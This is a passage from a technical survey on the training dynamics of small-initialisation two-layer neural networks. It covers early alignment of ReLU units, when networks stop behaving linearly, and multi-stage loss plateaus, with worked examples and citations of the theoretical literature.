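A unit's weight vector w_j turns uphill on G if its output weight a_j is positive, and downhill if a_j is negative. It stops turning where D(w) is parallel to w, and a direction where this happens is called an extremal vector. The possible directions of w can be divided into sectors, each with its own set of active data points. D is constant within a sector, so each sector contains at most one extremal vector. A unit that has settled at an extremal vector grows at a rate equal to the length of D there, so units at different extremal vectors can grow at very different rates.

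The extremal vectors depend only on the data. Maennel and colleagues concluded that, as the starting weights and the learning rate go to zero, a ReLU network of any width ends at one of finitely many functions. In one experiment, they trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points on a line, with labels alternating between 1 and 0. The network usually joined neighbouring points by straight lines when it started from small weights, but produced more complicated curves when it started from larger ones.

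Their argument assumed infinitesimal starting weights, but Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved a version for weights of finite size in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*. The weights start at scale λ/√H, and each output weight is at least as large in magnitude as the length of its unit's input weight vector, so it never changes sign. If λ is below a threshold, then by a time proportional to log(1/λ) every unit has either aligned with an extremal vector or become inactive on the whole data set, while the network's output is still close to zero. The threshold depends on the data but not on the width, so the result also applies to infinitely wide networks.

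The theorem excludes units that start almost exactly opposite to the direction in which they should turn, because these can take arbitrarily long to turn. It also requires G to have no saddle points, because units may turn arbitrarily slowly near them. Boursier and Flammarion note that all earlier analyses of complete training runs dealt with data sets that meet this requirement, and that most of these data sets had only one or two extremal vectors.

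Which units shape the network's function also depends on how much they grow. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) showed that, for classification with the logistic loss, units at the global extrema of G, where |G| is largest, outgrow all the others. These units then reach a small constant size without turning much, and the network behaves like a smaller one with a single unit for each global extremum. The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd number of inputs, although the experiments use the ordinary ReLU.

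All of these results depend on setting the network's output to zero in the residual. The overview *Compressive Sensing* (2026) stresses that this approximation is valid only while the outputs are small, and describes the extension to more than two layers as largely open.

### Two data points that split the hidden units

A small example shows how early a linear network can become the wrong model. Take two equally likely inputs, x_A = (1, 0) with label 2 and x_B = (−0.6, 0.8) with label 1. They have length one and are 127 degrees apart. The input-output correlation is

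β = ½(2x_A + x_B) = (0.7, 0.4), with Γ ≈ 0.81

In a linear network, all units turn towards the line through β. Since β·x_B = −0.1, the network's early output at x_B is negative, although the label there is positive.

For a ReLU network, G(u) = σ(u·x_A) + ½σ(u·x_B), and there are four sectors:

- **Active on x_A only.** D = x_A. The direction x_A is itself in this sector, so it is an extremal vector with growth rate 1.
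- **Active on x_B only.** D = ½x_B, so x_B is an extremal vector with growth rate 0.5.
- **Active on both.** D = β, but a unit pointing along β would be inactive on x_B. The sector has no resting direction, and units with positive output weights leave it towards x_A.
- **Active on neither.** D = 0, and the unit never moves.

If the starting directions are uniformly random, half of the units with positive output weights turn to x_A and about 35 per cent to x_B. The remaining 15 per cent are inactive from the start. Units with negative output weights shrink or become inactive, because both labels are positive.

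No unit at x_A is active on x_B, or the reverse, so the two groups do not interact. If u_A and u_B are the network's outputs at the two points, then for balanced weights

du_A/dt = u_A(2 − u_A)

du_B/dt = u_B(1 − u_B)

Each group behaves like a linear network trained on one data point. The table compares the ReLU network with a single linear network trained on both points. The times assume that the linear network and each group of ReLU units start from an aligned strength of 10⁻⁶.

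| | Linear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the growing units on the plateau | the line through β | x_A and x_B |
| Growth rate of the weights | 0.81 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Sign of the early output at x_A and x_B | positive, negative | positive, positive |
| Main drops in the loss | one, at about time 9 | two, at about times 7.3 and 13.8 |

The two networks start with almost the same loss, but well before either loss falls, their units point in different directions and their outputs at x_B have opposite signs. Rescaling time by a factor of two doesn't help either, because the ReLU network's loss first drops earlier than the linear network's, not later.

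*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) reports a simulation of a two-layer ReLU network with 50 hidden units, trained from small initial weights on a small two-dimensional data set. Units with positive output weights aligned with one direction and units with negative output weights aligned with another, except for those that became inactive. The loss then fell in two sharp drops.

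### Several linear networks in one

In such cases, a collection of linear networks can replace the single one. Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU network on two orthogonal data points and compared it with two linear networks, each trained on one of the points. The drops in the ReLU network's loss matched those of the two linear networks in timing and size. Two linear networks are still enough for any number of mutually orthogonal inputs, one for the examples with positive labels and one for those with negative labels. Units with positive output weights turn towards the label-weighted sum of the positive examples. This direction is orthogonal to all the negative examples, so these units do not respond to them.

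The contrast is greatest for XOR-like data, in which opposite points share a label. Place four points at e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and label the first two +1 and the others −1. The products yx then cancel, so β = 0. A linear network has no signal to follow and would remain near zero. For the ReLU network, however,

G(u) = ¼(|u₁| − |u₂|)

where u₁ and u₂ are the components of u along e₁ and e₂. This function has peaks at e₁ and −e₁ and lowest points at e₂ and −e₂. The units split into four groups, and Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of a ReLU network trained on four such points overlaps with the losses of four linear networks trained on one point each. The network as a whole nevertheless learns a nonlinear function.

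Tsoy and Konstantinov proved the same split for larger data sets clustered symmetrically around these four directions. When the clusters are tight, the probability that random starting weights give each direction at least one unit is at least about 1 − 4(3/4)^H, or 98.7 per cent for 20 hidden units. In their simulations with 4,096 units, almost all units ended up in the four predicted directions. The prediction also held when the lines through the clusters crossed at 60 degrees instead of 90, a case their proof for XOR data does not cover.

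The linear theory can still give growth rates and learning curves here, but only once the groups are known. Finding the groups requires the extremal vectors of G, which β alone does not determine.

### Data on which every unit is active

ReLU networks can also be linear without cancellation. If every training input x has a positive inner product with the weight vector w_j of every growing unit, then σ(w_j·x) = w_j·x for these units throughout the training set.

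Boursier and Flammarion analyse an example with three inputs close to (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and labels close to 1, 0 and 1. The labels and the inner products between the inputs are all positive, so there is a single extremal vector, which points along β and is active on all three inputs. Every unit with a positive output weight turns towards this vector, unless the unit was inactive on all the data from the start. The other units remain negligible.

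After alignment, the growing units follow the equations of a linear network at full speed, rather than at half speed as on symmetric data. In this example the network ends at the linear solution with some error left, although two hidden units could fit all three points.

The two networks agree only on the training inputs. At −x, all the growing units are inactive, so the ReLU network returns almost zero, whereas the linear network returns −v·x. On symmetric data, however, the two networks agree everywhere.

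### The effect of bias terms

The second coordinate of the inputs in the three-point example is close to 1, and fixing it at exactly 1 gives a network with one input and a bias in each hidden unit. Theoretical work usually treats biases this way, extending each input x to (x, 1) so that the last entry of w_j becomes the bias. The extended data can never be symmetric, because every extended input has 1 as its last entry and its mirror image has −1. The equivalence theorem relies on symmetric data, so it does not apply to networks with biases.

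Zhang and colleagues conclude that bias terms play an important part in learning nonlinear tasks. The workshop paper *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result, that ReLU networks with biases trained more like linear models in experiments with small starting weights. On nonlinear problems, this similarity appeared only early in learning. Biases could also produce early linearity in image classification.

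The first claim is mostly about which functions a network can represent and eventually learn. A bias moves a unit's kink away from the origin, which lets the network fit odd nonlinear functions that it otherwise could not. The second claim is mostly about how training proceeds, especially early on. Biases can make a network more linear at the start of training and still be necessary for it to become nonlinear later.

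The workshop finding is empirical, but early alignment suggests two possible mechanisms. The first follows from an observation by Maennel and colleagues. Suppose that all inputs have length less than one and all labels are positive. After the extension, any two inputs have a positive inner product, since x·x′ + 1 is greater than zero. There is then only one extremal vector, and it is active on the whole data set, so the network starts out linear on the training data, as in the three-point example. This argument requires short inputs. If x has 100 coordinates of unit variance, its length is about 10, and the added 1 makes little difference.

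The other mechanism also works for long inputs. Take white Gaussian inputs and the linear target y = Γ b·x. For a unit with weight p > 0 along b and bias k,

G = Γ p Φ(k/p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, so that Φ(k/p) is the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active. Among all weights and biases of the same total length, G is largest when k is about 0.62p. A positive bias thus develops during alignment, and the unit becomes active on 73 per cent of the inputs instead of 50. Its weights grow at a rate of 0.62Γ, compared with 0.5Γ without a bias and Γ in a linear network.

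For this target, the biases bring the ReLU network's training speed closer to the linear network's, but they also make its function slightly nonlinear. Between the kinks of the positive and negative units, both groups are active and the slope is twice as large as it is elsewhere. A linear function still accounts for about 98 per cent of the output's variance. Whether the closer speed or the added nonlinearity matters more in the workshop experiments would depend on the data and on the measure of similarity.

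According to Zhang and colleagues, Holzmüller and Steinwart (2022) found that two-layer leaky ReLU networks with biases starting at zero performed linear regression on certain data with a single input variable. The biases never moved far from zero, even though the networks could have used them to represent nonlinear functions.

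## What ends the approximation

A network with a smooth activation can leave the first plateau, fit the whole linear part of the target and still train almost exactly like a linear network. In a wide network, the approximation usually ends because of the nonlinear residual, the nonlinear part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. This residual affects small weights only through the curvature of the activation, so its effect builds up slowly. In a narrow network, the pre-activations may leave the activation's linear range much earlier.

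### Four events and how to detect them

The table lists the events in the order they can occur in a narrow network. A wide network may reach the linear solution while its pre-activations are still small.

| Event | What to measure | What it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations leave the linear range | How much of the variance of f(x) a linear fit to f(x) leaves unexplained | Agreement of the functions, unless the errors of different units cancel |
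| The output becomes comparable to the linear part of the target | The length of E[(y − f(x))x], divided by Γ | Exponential growth of the weights, but not the agreement |
| The network reaches the linear solution | The difference from a copy trained on the best linear fit to the target | The agreement, after a delay |
| Hidden units that acted alike become different | Ratios of unit sizes, and angles between the vectors w_j | Agreement of the weights |

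An experimenter could detect the first event by recording the pre-activations. Rawal and DeWeese do something similar in their proof, which applies until either the largest of the small layers or the typical largest pre-activation reaches a fixed small level. Checking pre-activations is too strict a test of the whole network, because the errors of many slightly nonlinear units can cancel. Regressing the output f(x) on x measures the error that remains after this cancellation.

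The second event changes the growth law without affecting the comparison, because the term −Σv slows both networks in the same way.

One can detect the effect of the nonlinear residual by training two copies of the network from the same starting weights, one on the target y and the other on its best linear fit w⋆·x. A linear network's weights would follow the same path in both cases, because they depend on the target only through β, which is the same for y and w⋆·x. Any difference between the two nonlinear copies therefore comes from the nonlinear residual. The comparison also separates this effect from the curvature error, which is present even when the target is linear.

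In a linear network with one output, the ratios between the sizes of aligned units stay constant during training. If these ratios change, or the angle between two units grows, the linear description of the weights has failed. But even while that description holds and all units share one direction b, the network can be a strongly nonlinear function of b·x.

### Why escape need not be the end

The pre-activations are still small when training escapes the first plateau, even though this escape is the most visible event in the loss curve. What happens next depends on the width.

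In a linear network with one Gaussian input, a single unit and Γ = 1, the product of the two weights is a quarter of its value at the linear solution when both weights have grown to 0.5. If the unit is tanh, its pre-activations then have standard deviation 0.5 and its gain is already about 17 per cent too low, so the network leaves the linear range during the main drop in the loss. With 100 equal units, by the earlier estimate, the gain is only one per cent too low even at the linear solution, so the network stays in the linear range throughout that drop.

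### How long a network stays near the linear solution

At the linear solution, the residual r = y − f(x) is uncorrelated with every input. The linear terms in the training equations vanish, and the first nonlinear terms are all that is left. The following is a scaling estimate, not a published theorem. It takes α = 1 and a hidden unit with a_j = n and w_j = nb, where b is the unit vector along the signal:

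da_j/dt ≈ c_q n^q E[r (b·x)^q]

dw_j/dt ≈ q c_q n^q E[r (b·x)^(q−1) x]

Both rates are proportional to n^q, so the size of the unit obeys

dn/dt ≈ C n^q

where C is of the order of c_q E[r (b·x)^q]. If H units share a linear map of strength s, each has size n₀ = √(s/H) when this growth begins. The time needed to reach a size of order one is then

- about 1/(Cn₀) = (1/C) √(H/s) for q = 2,
- about 1/(2Cn₀²) = H/(2Cs) for q = 3.

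Neither time depends on the starting scale ε. With s = C = 1 and 100 units, the stay lasts for a time of about 10 for q = 2 and 50 for q = 3. With 10,000 units, these times rise to about 100 and 5,000. The first doubling of n takes half the total time for q = 2 and three quarters for q = 3, so the loss stays almost flat for most of this period and then drops.

*On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a loss curve of this shape. When training starts from small weights, the loss plateaus, descends, and then plateaus again. As the network gets wider, the rate at which the loss falls on the second plateau becomes negligible compared with the rate during the descent. This fits the estimate, although other mechanisms can also produce a second plateau.

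The estimate holds only if the residual correlates with (b·x)^q and the correlation has the right sign. For q = 2, whether a unit grows or shrinks depends on the sign of its output weight, so about half of the units grow and the rest shrink. For q = 3, it depends on the sign of the product of a_j and w_j·b, which is positive for every aligned unit, so the residual pushes all aligned units in the same direction. With tanh, they grow if the target flattens along b, as tanh(3b·x) does, but not if it steepens, as b·x + (b·x)³ does.

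Symmetry can prevent a nonlinear residual from ever ending the approximation. A bias-free tanh network is an odd function, so an even residual has no effect on it when the inputs are symmetric. GELU and SiLU differ from u/2 only by an even function, so bias-free networks with these activations cannot fit an odd residual. In both cases, if the rest of the target is linear, the best achievable function is also linear.

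### The learning times of Berthier, Montanari and Zhou

The closest published analysis is by Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2023), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*. They study a target that depends on one direction, y = φ(u⋆·x), with white Gaussian inputs and the network

f(x) = (1/H) [a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_H σ(w_H·x)]

Every w_j keeps length one, and the output weights start at order one. The small parameter is the ratio η of the first layer's step size to the second's, so for small η the output weights train much faster than the first layer. The paper's symbol for this ratio is ε, but it is unrelated to the starting scale. The width and the number of inputs go to infinity before η goes to zero.

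They expand φ and σ in Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree, all mutually uncorrelated for a Gaussian input. Let φ_k and σ_k be the coefficients of degree k, and let s_j = w_j·u⋆ be the overlap of unit j with the target direction. In the limit, the loss becomes a sum with one term for each degree:

L = ½ Σ_k (φ_k − σ_k × average of a_j s_j^k)²

Each overlap starts near zero. While overlaps are small, s_j^k is much smaller for higher k, so the network fits the low degrees first. Berthier and colleagues call this the canonical learning order and propose the following times:

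| Part of the target | When the network learns it | Duration of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | η | η |
| Linear | √η log(1/η) / (4\|σ₁φ₁\|) | √η |
| Quadratic | η^(1/4) | η^(1/3) |
| Degree l > 2 | η^(1/(2l)) | η^(1/(l+1)) |

All entries except the linear learning time are order-of-magnitude estimates. The logarithm arises for the same reason as in a linear network. The output weights a_j and the overlaps s_j drive each other's growth, so both grow exponentially until their product can fit the linear part. By then, a_j is of order η^(−1/4) and s_j is of order η^(1/4).

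In this model, the pre-activations have variance one from the start, so no hidden unit is ever confined to a small linear range. After the linear stage, the network still computes a constant plus a linear function to leading order, because the units' nonlinear outputs point in random directions and cancel in the average. Pre-activations outside the linear range are therefore not enough to show that the network's function is nonlinear.

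For the later stages, Berthier and colleagues analyse a simplified model whose activation is a single Hermite polynomial of degree l ≥ 2. If the rescaled weights start at size n₀ and enough of them have suitable signs, the network learns its target after a time of order n₀^(−(l−1)), within a window of fixed length. The power is the same as in the estimate above, with l in place of q. If all units have the wrong sign and their overlaps are not large enough relative to their output weights, the overlaps shrink to zero and the units no longer contribute to learning higher degrees.

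The two settings roughly match if the overlap η^(1/4) is identified with n₀ = H^(−1/2). The quadratic part then takes about √H times as long as the linear part, ignoring the logarithm, as in the estimate for q = 2. If the activation has both quadratic and cubic terms, the cubic part would take a time of order H^(2/3) instead of H, because the weights have already grown while the network learned the quadratic part.

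Berthier and colleagues simulated the reduced equations with 10 ReLU units and a target of degree two. The constant, linear and quadratic parts appeared in clearly separate stages at η = 10⁻⁶, but the separation was weaker at η = 10⁻³. They could not test the cubic stage, because separating it would require a much smaller η and an impractically long simulation. They also note that the network never learns the part of degree k if σ_k is zero, and that the parts are not learned in this order if the target has no constant or linear part.

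### Parts already learned still matter

*Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) shows that the simplified model should not ignore what the network has already learned. Working in the same infinite-width setting, Gerbelot and Mourrat prove the proposed learning times for the constant and linear parts when all the coefficients σ_k and φ_k are positive. At the quadratic stage, however, the terms that keep the constant and linear parts fitted remain as large as the quadratic term.

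The same correction applies to the scaling estimate. If H units of size n grow at the rate Cn^q, their combined linear output drifts at a rate of order HCn^(q+1), which equals Csn^(q−1) because s = Hn^2. The linear terms in the training equations oppose this drift at a rate of order sg, where g is the remaining linear error. The two balance when g is of order Cn^(q−1). This error is small, but it acts on each unit with a force ng of order Cn^q, the same order as the force that started the growth.

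For q = 2 and the units that the residual drives to grow, the corrected equation is

dn_j/dt ≈ n_j (C n_j − g)

where g keeps the total linear output, the sum of all n_j², constant. If the growing units all had equal size, they could expand only until the shrinking units had given up their share of the linear output, and growth would then stop. With unequal sizes, units with Cn_j above g continue to grow and the others shrink. The network fits the nonlinear residual by enlarging a few units and using the rest to hold the linear part in place.

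In Gerbelot and Mourrat's simulations of the quadratic stage, a small fraction of the units grows strongly while the others rearrange to preserve the constant and linear parts. The quadratic signal also begins to grow rapidly much later than in a calculation that ignores the parts already learned. They prove that a flow with exact constraints on the constant and linear parts describes the true dynamics on the time scale η^(1/4), but only until the weights reach a fixed multiple of the size they had at the end of the linear stage. It is still a conjecture that the network finishes learning the quadratic part on this time scale.

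The correction leaves the powers of H in the estimate plausible but makes its constants unreliable. The feedback lengthens the wait, while unequal starting weights shorten it because the largest of 100 Gaussian weights is almost three times the typical size.

### A weak linear mode or a nonlinear feature first?

In a network with several outputs, the nonlinear residual can start to affect training before the network has learned all the linear modes. The network learns the second mode about (1/s₂ − 1/s₁) log(1/ε) after the first, and this delay grows without limit as ε shrinks. The time it takes to learn a nonlinear feature along a direction that the units already occupy depends on the width instead.

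Suppose the modes have strengths 1 and 0.5 and the aligned starting strength is u₀ = 10⁻¹². The network then learns the second mode about 13 time units after the first. The table compares this wait with the estimates for a nonlinear feature, using C = 1 and the first mode's strength s = 1.

| Further time after the first mode | H = 100 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Second linear mode | 13 | 13 |
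| Nonlinear feature, q = 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Nonlinear feature, q = 3 | 50 | 5,000 |

With 100 units and q = 2, the nonlinear feature may appear slightly before the second linear mode, but the estimated times, 10 and 13, are too rough and too close together to be sure. Reducing u₀ to 10⁻⁴⁰ lengthens the wait for the linear mode to about 45, so the nonlinear feature more clearly comes first. With 10,000 units, the linear mode appears well before the nonlinear feature, and reversing that order would require u₀ to be about 10⁻⁸⁷.

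The order of the limits therefore matters. As ε goes to zero at fixed width, the network learns the nonlinear feature first and never passes through the full linear solution, whereas as the width grows at fixed ε, it learns all the linear modes first. A theorem about vanishing initialisation and an experiment on a very wide network can therefore give different learning orders and both be correct.

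This comparison assumes that the feature lies along an occupied direction. If the feature needs a direction in which the weights are still of size ε, the delay before the network learns it also depends on ε, and a smaller ε may no longer favour it.

### Targets with no linear phase

If Γ = 0, the target has no linear part, and a linear network started near zero stays there. Rawal and DeWeese note that the nonlinear network can then escape only through higher-order terms, and on a different time scale. For GELU or SiLU, the quadratic term dominates. Up to the constant factor c₂, the weights follow the equations given earlier for u tanh u, in which the matrix D = E[yxxᵀ] takes the place of β.

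For a purely quadratic target such as x₁² − 1, or for XOR, whose matrix D has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, growth from scale ε takes a time of order 1/ε. At ε = 10⁻³ this is of order 1,000, whereas log(1/ε) is about 6.9. Until the weights grow, the loss matches that of a linear network only because both networks' outputs are close to zero.

A bias-free tanh network cannot learn XOR at all, because it computes an odd function and XOR is even. But a ReLU network needs only a time of order log(1/ε) to learn it, since its hidden units already respond differently to the four inputs during early alignment.

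A small but nonzero Γ gives a short linear phase. With α = 1, the linear terms drive a unit of size n at a rate of about Γn and the quadratic terms at about c₂‖D‖n², where ‖D‖ is the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue of D. The two rates are equal when n reaches Γ/(c₂‖D‖). For white inputs, the linear solution requires n = √(Γ/H), so the network reaches it before the rates are equal only if H is larger than about (c₂‖D‖)²/Γ. With Γ = 0.01 and c₂‖D‖ = 1, the network needs more than about 100 units.

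*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the linear phase on purpose by using activations with zero slope at zero. It studies polynomial targets that depend on a few unknown directions. Early in training, each hidden unit evolves almost independently of the others, as if its weights were repeatedly multiplied by a matrix of second-order correlations between inputs and targets. Too few of these steps leave noise from the finite sample, and too many turn all units towards the strongest direction. If the first layer's training stops at an intermediate time and the second layer is then trained, the network can learn the target from a number of examples nearly proportional to the input dimension.

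### Information exponent and leap

The condition Γ > 0 is the first case of a wider classification by information exponent, which Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues introduced in 2021 for targets y = φ(u⋆·x) with white Gaussian inputs. The information exponent is the smallest degree k ≥ 1 for which the Hermite coefficient φ_k is nonzero. Here |φ₁| = Γ, so the exponent is one exactly when there is a linear signal.

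The exponent determines how hard it is to find the direction u⋆ among d inputs. A random unit vector has an overlap m of about 1/√d with u⋆. For a single unit of fixed length, the overlap initially grows as

dm/dt ∝ m^(k−1)

This takes a fixed time for k = 1, time of order log d for k = 2, and time of order d^((k−2)/2) for k ≥ 3. When each training step uses one new example, it takes roughly d examples for k = 1 and, up to logarithmic factors, d^(k−1) for k ≥ 2.

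Targets that depend on several directions can be easier to learn than their individual terms suggest, because a term learned early can help with a later one. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap, which is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. With Gaussian inputs, powers count too, so x₂² − 1 counts as two if x₂ has not appeared before. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the results of Abbe's group require about d^L examples for a target with leap L.

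The leap also shows when the stay near the linear solution depends on ε. Suppose that the linear phase has turned all units towards x₁, with size n = 1/√H, while their weights δ on the other inputs are still of order ε. The same kind of scaling argument gives:

| Target | Leap | Early growth of δ | Time near the linear solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | 1 | n² | √H |
| x₁ + x₂x₃ | 2 | nδ | √H log(1/ε) |
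| x₁ + x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | nδ² | √H/ε |

The first two rows assume an activation with a quadratic term, and the last assumes a cubic term. In x₁ + x₁x₂, the weights on x₁ immediately create a gradient on x₂. In x₁ + x₂x₃, the weights on x₂ and x₃ must amplify each other from their tiny initial values. This takes time of order log(1/ε), as does learning a second linear mode, so reducing ε does not change which is learned first. For x₁ + x₂x₃x₄, a smaller ε delays the nonlinear feature far more than the linear mode.

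### Identical hidden units and specialisation

Two hidden units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so gradient flow keeps them equal. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) describes a more general pattern in which training preserves sets of weights that stay unchanged when units swap places, and a wide network inherits the stationary points of every narrower network it contains. Training near such a point can be slow because many units function as one.

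For example, with white inputs and the target tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), the vector β points along (1, 1), halfway between the two features, and every hidden unit turns towards that line during the linear phase. A linear network does not separate the units afterwards, because the gradient of each w_j is a multiple of the same vector β − Σv.

In a tanh network, the cubic terms can separate them. Let δ now be the component of w_j along (1, −1), and let n again be the unit's size. Near the linear solution, the expansion gives

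dδ/dt ∝ n²δ

Small differences between the units therefore grow exponentially. Some units turn towards x₁ and others towards x₂, which is called specialisation. While n stays roughly constant, the time before specialisation depends on the logarithm of the initial differences, and it is longer in wide networks because n is smaller.

Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze, and David Saad and Sara Solla, analysed such plateaus in 1995 with methods from statistical physics. In their models, a student network with fixed output weights learns from examples generated by a teacher network of the same type. When the networks have many inputs, a few overlaps between the weight vectors of student and teacher are enough to describe training. At first, each of the student's hidden units comes to overlap nearly equally with all the teacher's units, and the error stops falling. Eventually the small differences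 between these overlaps grow, each student unit turns towards one teacher unit, and the error falls again.

This plateau can occur without small output weights or a saddle at the origin. The student's function can be nonlinear during the plateau, since identical units can together compute a nonlinear function of their common direction. The linear approximation may therefore end well before the units specialise. Rawal and DeWeese point to later geometric work that traced families of such plateaus to redundant hidden units. They also point to evidence that the input covariance strongly affects how long the plateaus last and whether they are visible in the loss.

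## What networks learn after they stop behaving linearly

After the linear phase, a network may learn the rest of its target in a series of plateaus and drops in the loss, or it may stop near the linear solution and never fit the rest. Theorists have analyzed training from start to finish only on special data sets. More general frameworks describe how small weights behave near a saddle, but they mostly do not prove that training moves on to the next saddle.

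### Orthogonal inputs: separate drops for positive and negative labels

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs*, prove a complete history for two-layer ReLU networks. The n inputs are mutually orthogonal unit vectors, so there are at most as many examples as input dimensions. No label is zero, and each unit starts balanced, with |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. The input-output correlation splits into a part from the positive labels and a part from the negative ones:

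β = D₊ + D₋, where D₊ = (1/n) × (the sum of yx over the examples with y > 0)

Suppose that D₊ is longer than D₋. Training then goes through four phases:

1. **Alignment.** Units with positive output weights that are active on all positive examples turn towards D₊. Units with negative output weights that are active on all negative examples turn towards −D₋. All weights stay small.
2. **First drop.** At about time ln(1/ε)/‖D₊‖, the units along D₊ grow and fit all the positive labels together. Their directions hardly change, and the other units stay small.
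3. **Second drop.** The network waits near a saddle until about time ln(1/ε)/‖D₋‖. Then the units along −D₋ grow and fit the negative labels.
4. **Convergence.** The remaining error falls exponentially to zero.

In each drop, the growing group follows the sigmoid of a linear network. If u₊ is the sum of the squared lengths of the input vectors along D₊, then

du₊/dt ≈ 2u₊(‖D₊‖ − u₊/n)

For example, with four orthogonal inputs labeled 2.4, 3.2, −1.2 and −1.6, ‖D₊‖ = 1 and ‖D₋‖ = 0.5, so for ε = 10⁻³ the drops come at about times 6.9 and 13.8. A linear network can also fit these four points exactly, but in a single drop at about time 6.2.

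The two networks end at different functions. As ε goes to zero, the ReLU network converges to a solution with the smallest sum of squared weights of any that fits the data. This solution is equivalent to two hidden units, one along D₊ and one along −D₋. In the example, its squared weights add up to 12. A ReLU network would need a pair of opposite units to compute the linear fit, and their squared weights would add up to about 17.9. Boursier and colleagues point out that this result contradicts an earlier conjecture that a network learns a linear function whenever one fits the data.

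The theorem requires at least one suitable unit of each sign at the start. A random unit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being active on all of ten given orthogonal inputs, and half of the units that are active on all ten have the wrong output sign. The required width therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples, and the required starting scale shrinks exponentially. Boursier and colleagues expect the loss to still reach zero in narrower networks, but with more kinks in the final function and one saddle for each kink.

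An experiment tested this history with 60 hidden units and two orthogonal data points. Gradient descent left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000, a ratio close to the factor of two predicted from the lengths of D₊ and D₋. When the inputs were not orthogonal, units kept turning while they grew. The proof does not cover this case because it requires all turning to end before growth begins. It allows inner products between inputs only of the order of ε.

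### Two close points with opposite labels: four phases

*Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2023) studies a classification problem in which units start and stop responding to examples long after the early alignment. The data are copies of two unit vectors, x₊ with label +1 and x₋ with label −1, separated by a small angle Δ. There are p times as many copies of x₊ as of x₋, with p cos Δ > 1. The loss is exponential, e^(−yf(x)), so the input weights grow forever and only their directions can converge. The output weights stay fixed at ±ν/√H, and the input weight vectors start at the much smaller length ε/√H.

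The table follows the units that remain active on at least one point. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the sign of the output weight.

| Phase | Positive units respond to | Negative units respond to | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment | both points, by the end | x₋ only, by the end | p/(1 + p), by the end |
| 2. Plateau and escape | both points | x₋ only | p/(1 + p), then 100% |
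| 3. Deactivation | x₊ only | x₋ only | 100% |
| 4. Reactivation | x₊ only | both points | 100% |

In the first phase, the positive units turn towards β, as they would in a linear network. Since the inputs are close together and most labels are positive, β has a positive inner product with both points, and the network classifies everything as positive. With p = 4, its accuracy is 80 per cent. The negative units turn to a direction perpendicular to x₊. Between 21 and 29 per cent of all units remain active as positive units, and between 7.5 and 20.5 per cent as negative ones. The rest become permanently inactive on both points.

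This phase is short, lasting a time of order √(ε/ν), because the fixed output weights remove the slow feedback between layers. The accuracy plateau that follows lasts for a time of order p/(ν²Δ²), so halving the angle makes it about four times as long. Smaller input weights do not prevent this plateau. After accuracy reaches 100 per cent, the second phase continues for some time, during which the same units keep responding to each point.

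The positive units then stop responding to x₋ almost simultaneously. Each point now has its own group of units, which Wang and Ma describe as almost the simplest network that can separate the classes. This arrangement lasts only for a fraction of order Δ² of the time already elapsed. Then all the negative units start responding to x₊ at the same moment. After that, no unit changes which points it responds to, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t.

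In the final solution, the positive units are perpendicular to x₋. The direction of the negative units depends on how many units of each sign survived the first phase, and therefore on the random starting weights. A plane through the origin separates the two points, so a linear network could solve the task. The ReLU network nevertheless ends at a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for a local optimum of the max-margin problem but is not one.

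Wang and Ma simulated these phases with p = 4 and an angle of 12 degrees. Alignment was complete by t = 200, but the second phase lasted until about t = 50,000. They saw similar phases after adding random noise to the data points, a case the theorem does not cover. Earlier accounts of the whole of training for classification used easier data. On that data, the network classifies every example correctly soon after alignment, and its units then keep the same responses.

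### Alternating Gradient Flows

Both histories depend on knowing in advance which groups of units will form. Kunin and colleagues propose a procedure for finding the groups one after another in any two-layer network with σ(0) = 0. A unit is dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once they have reached order one. Dormant units barely affect the residual r, so each of them evolves independently. Its utility measures how well its output correlates with the residual:

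U_j = a_j E[r σ(w_j·x)]

On the first plateau, r equals y, and U_j is a_j times the function G that governs early alignment in ReLU networks. On later plateaus, r is the part of y that the active units do not yet fit.

Let n_j be the length of all the weights of unit j taken together, and let k be the lowest power of n_j in the utility. For the identity, tanh and the ReLU, k = 2. For a quadratic activation, k = 3. The length of a dormant unit obeys

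dn_j/dt ≈ k n_j^(k−1) Ū_j

where Ū_j is the utility after rescaling the weights to length one. The direction turns at a speed proportional to n_j^(k−2), which for small weights is much faster than the growth in length. The procedure, Alternating Gradient Flows, replaces training by the following steps:

1. Start with all units dormant and r = y.
2. Hold r fixed. Let each dormant unit turn in the direction that raises its utility, and add up its utility over time.
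3. When the accumulated utility of some unit reaches the value at which its length would be one, make that unit active.
4. Let all active units minimise the loss together by gradient flow, with the dormant units' output set to zero.
5. Compute the new residual. If an active unit has returned to zero, count it as dormant again. Go back to step 2, and stop when no dormant units remain or the loss is at a local minimum.

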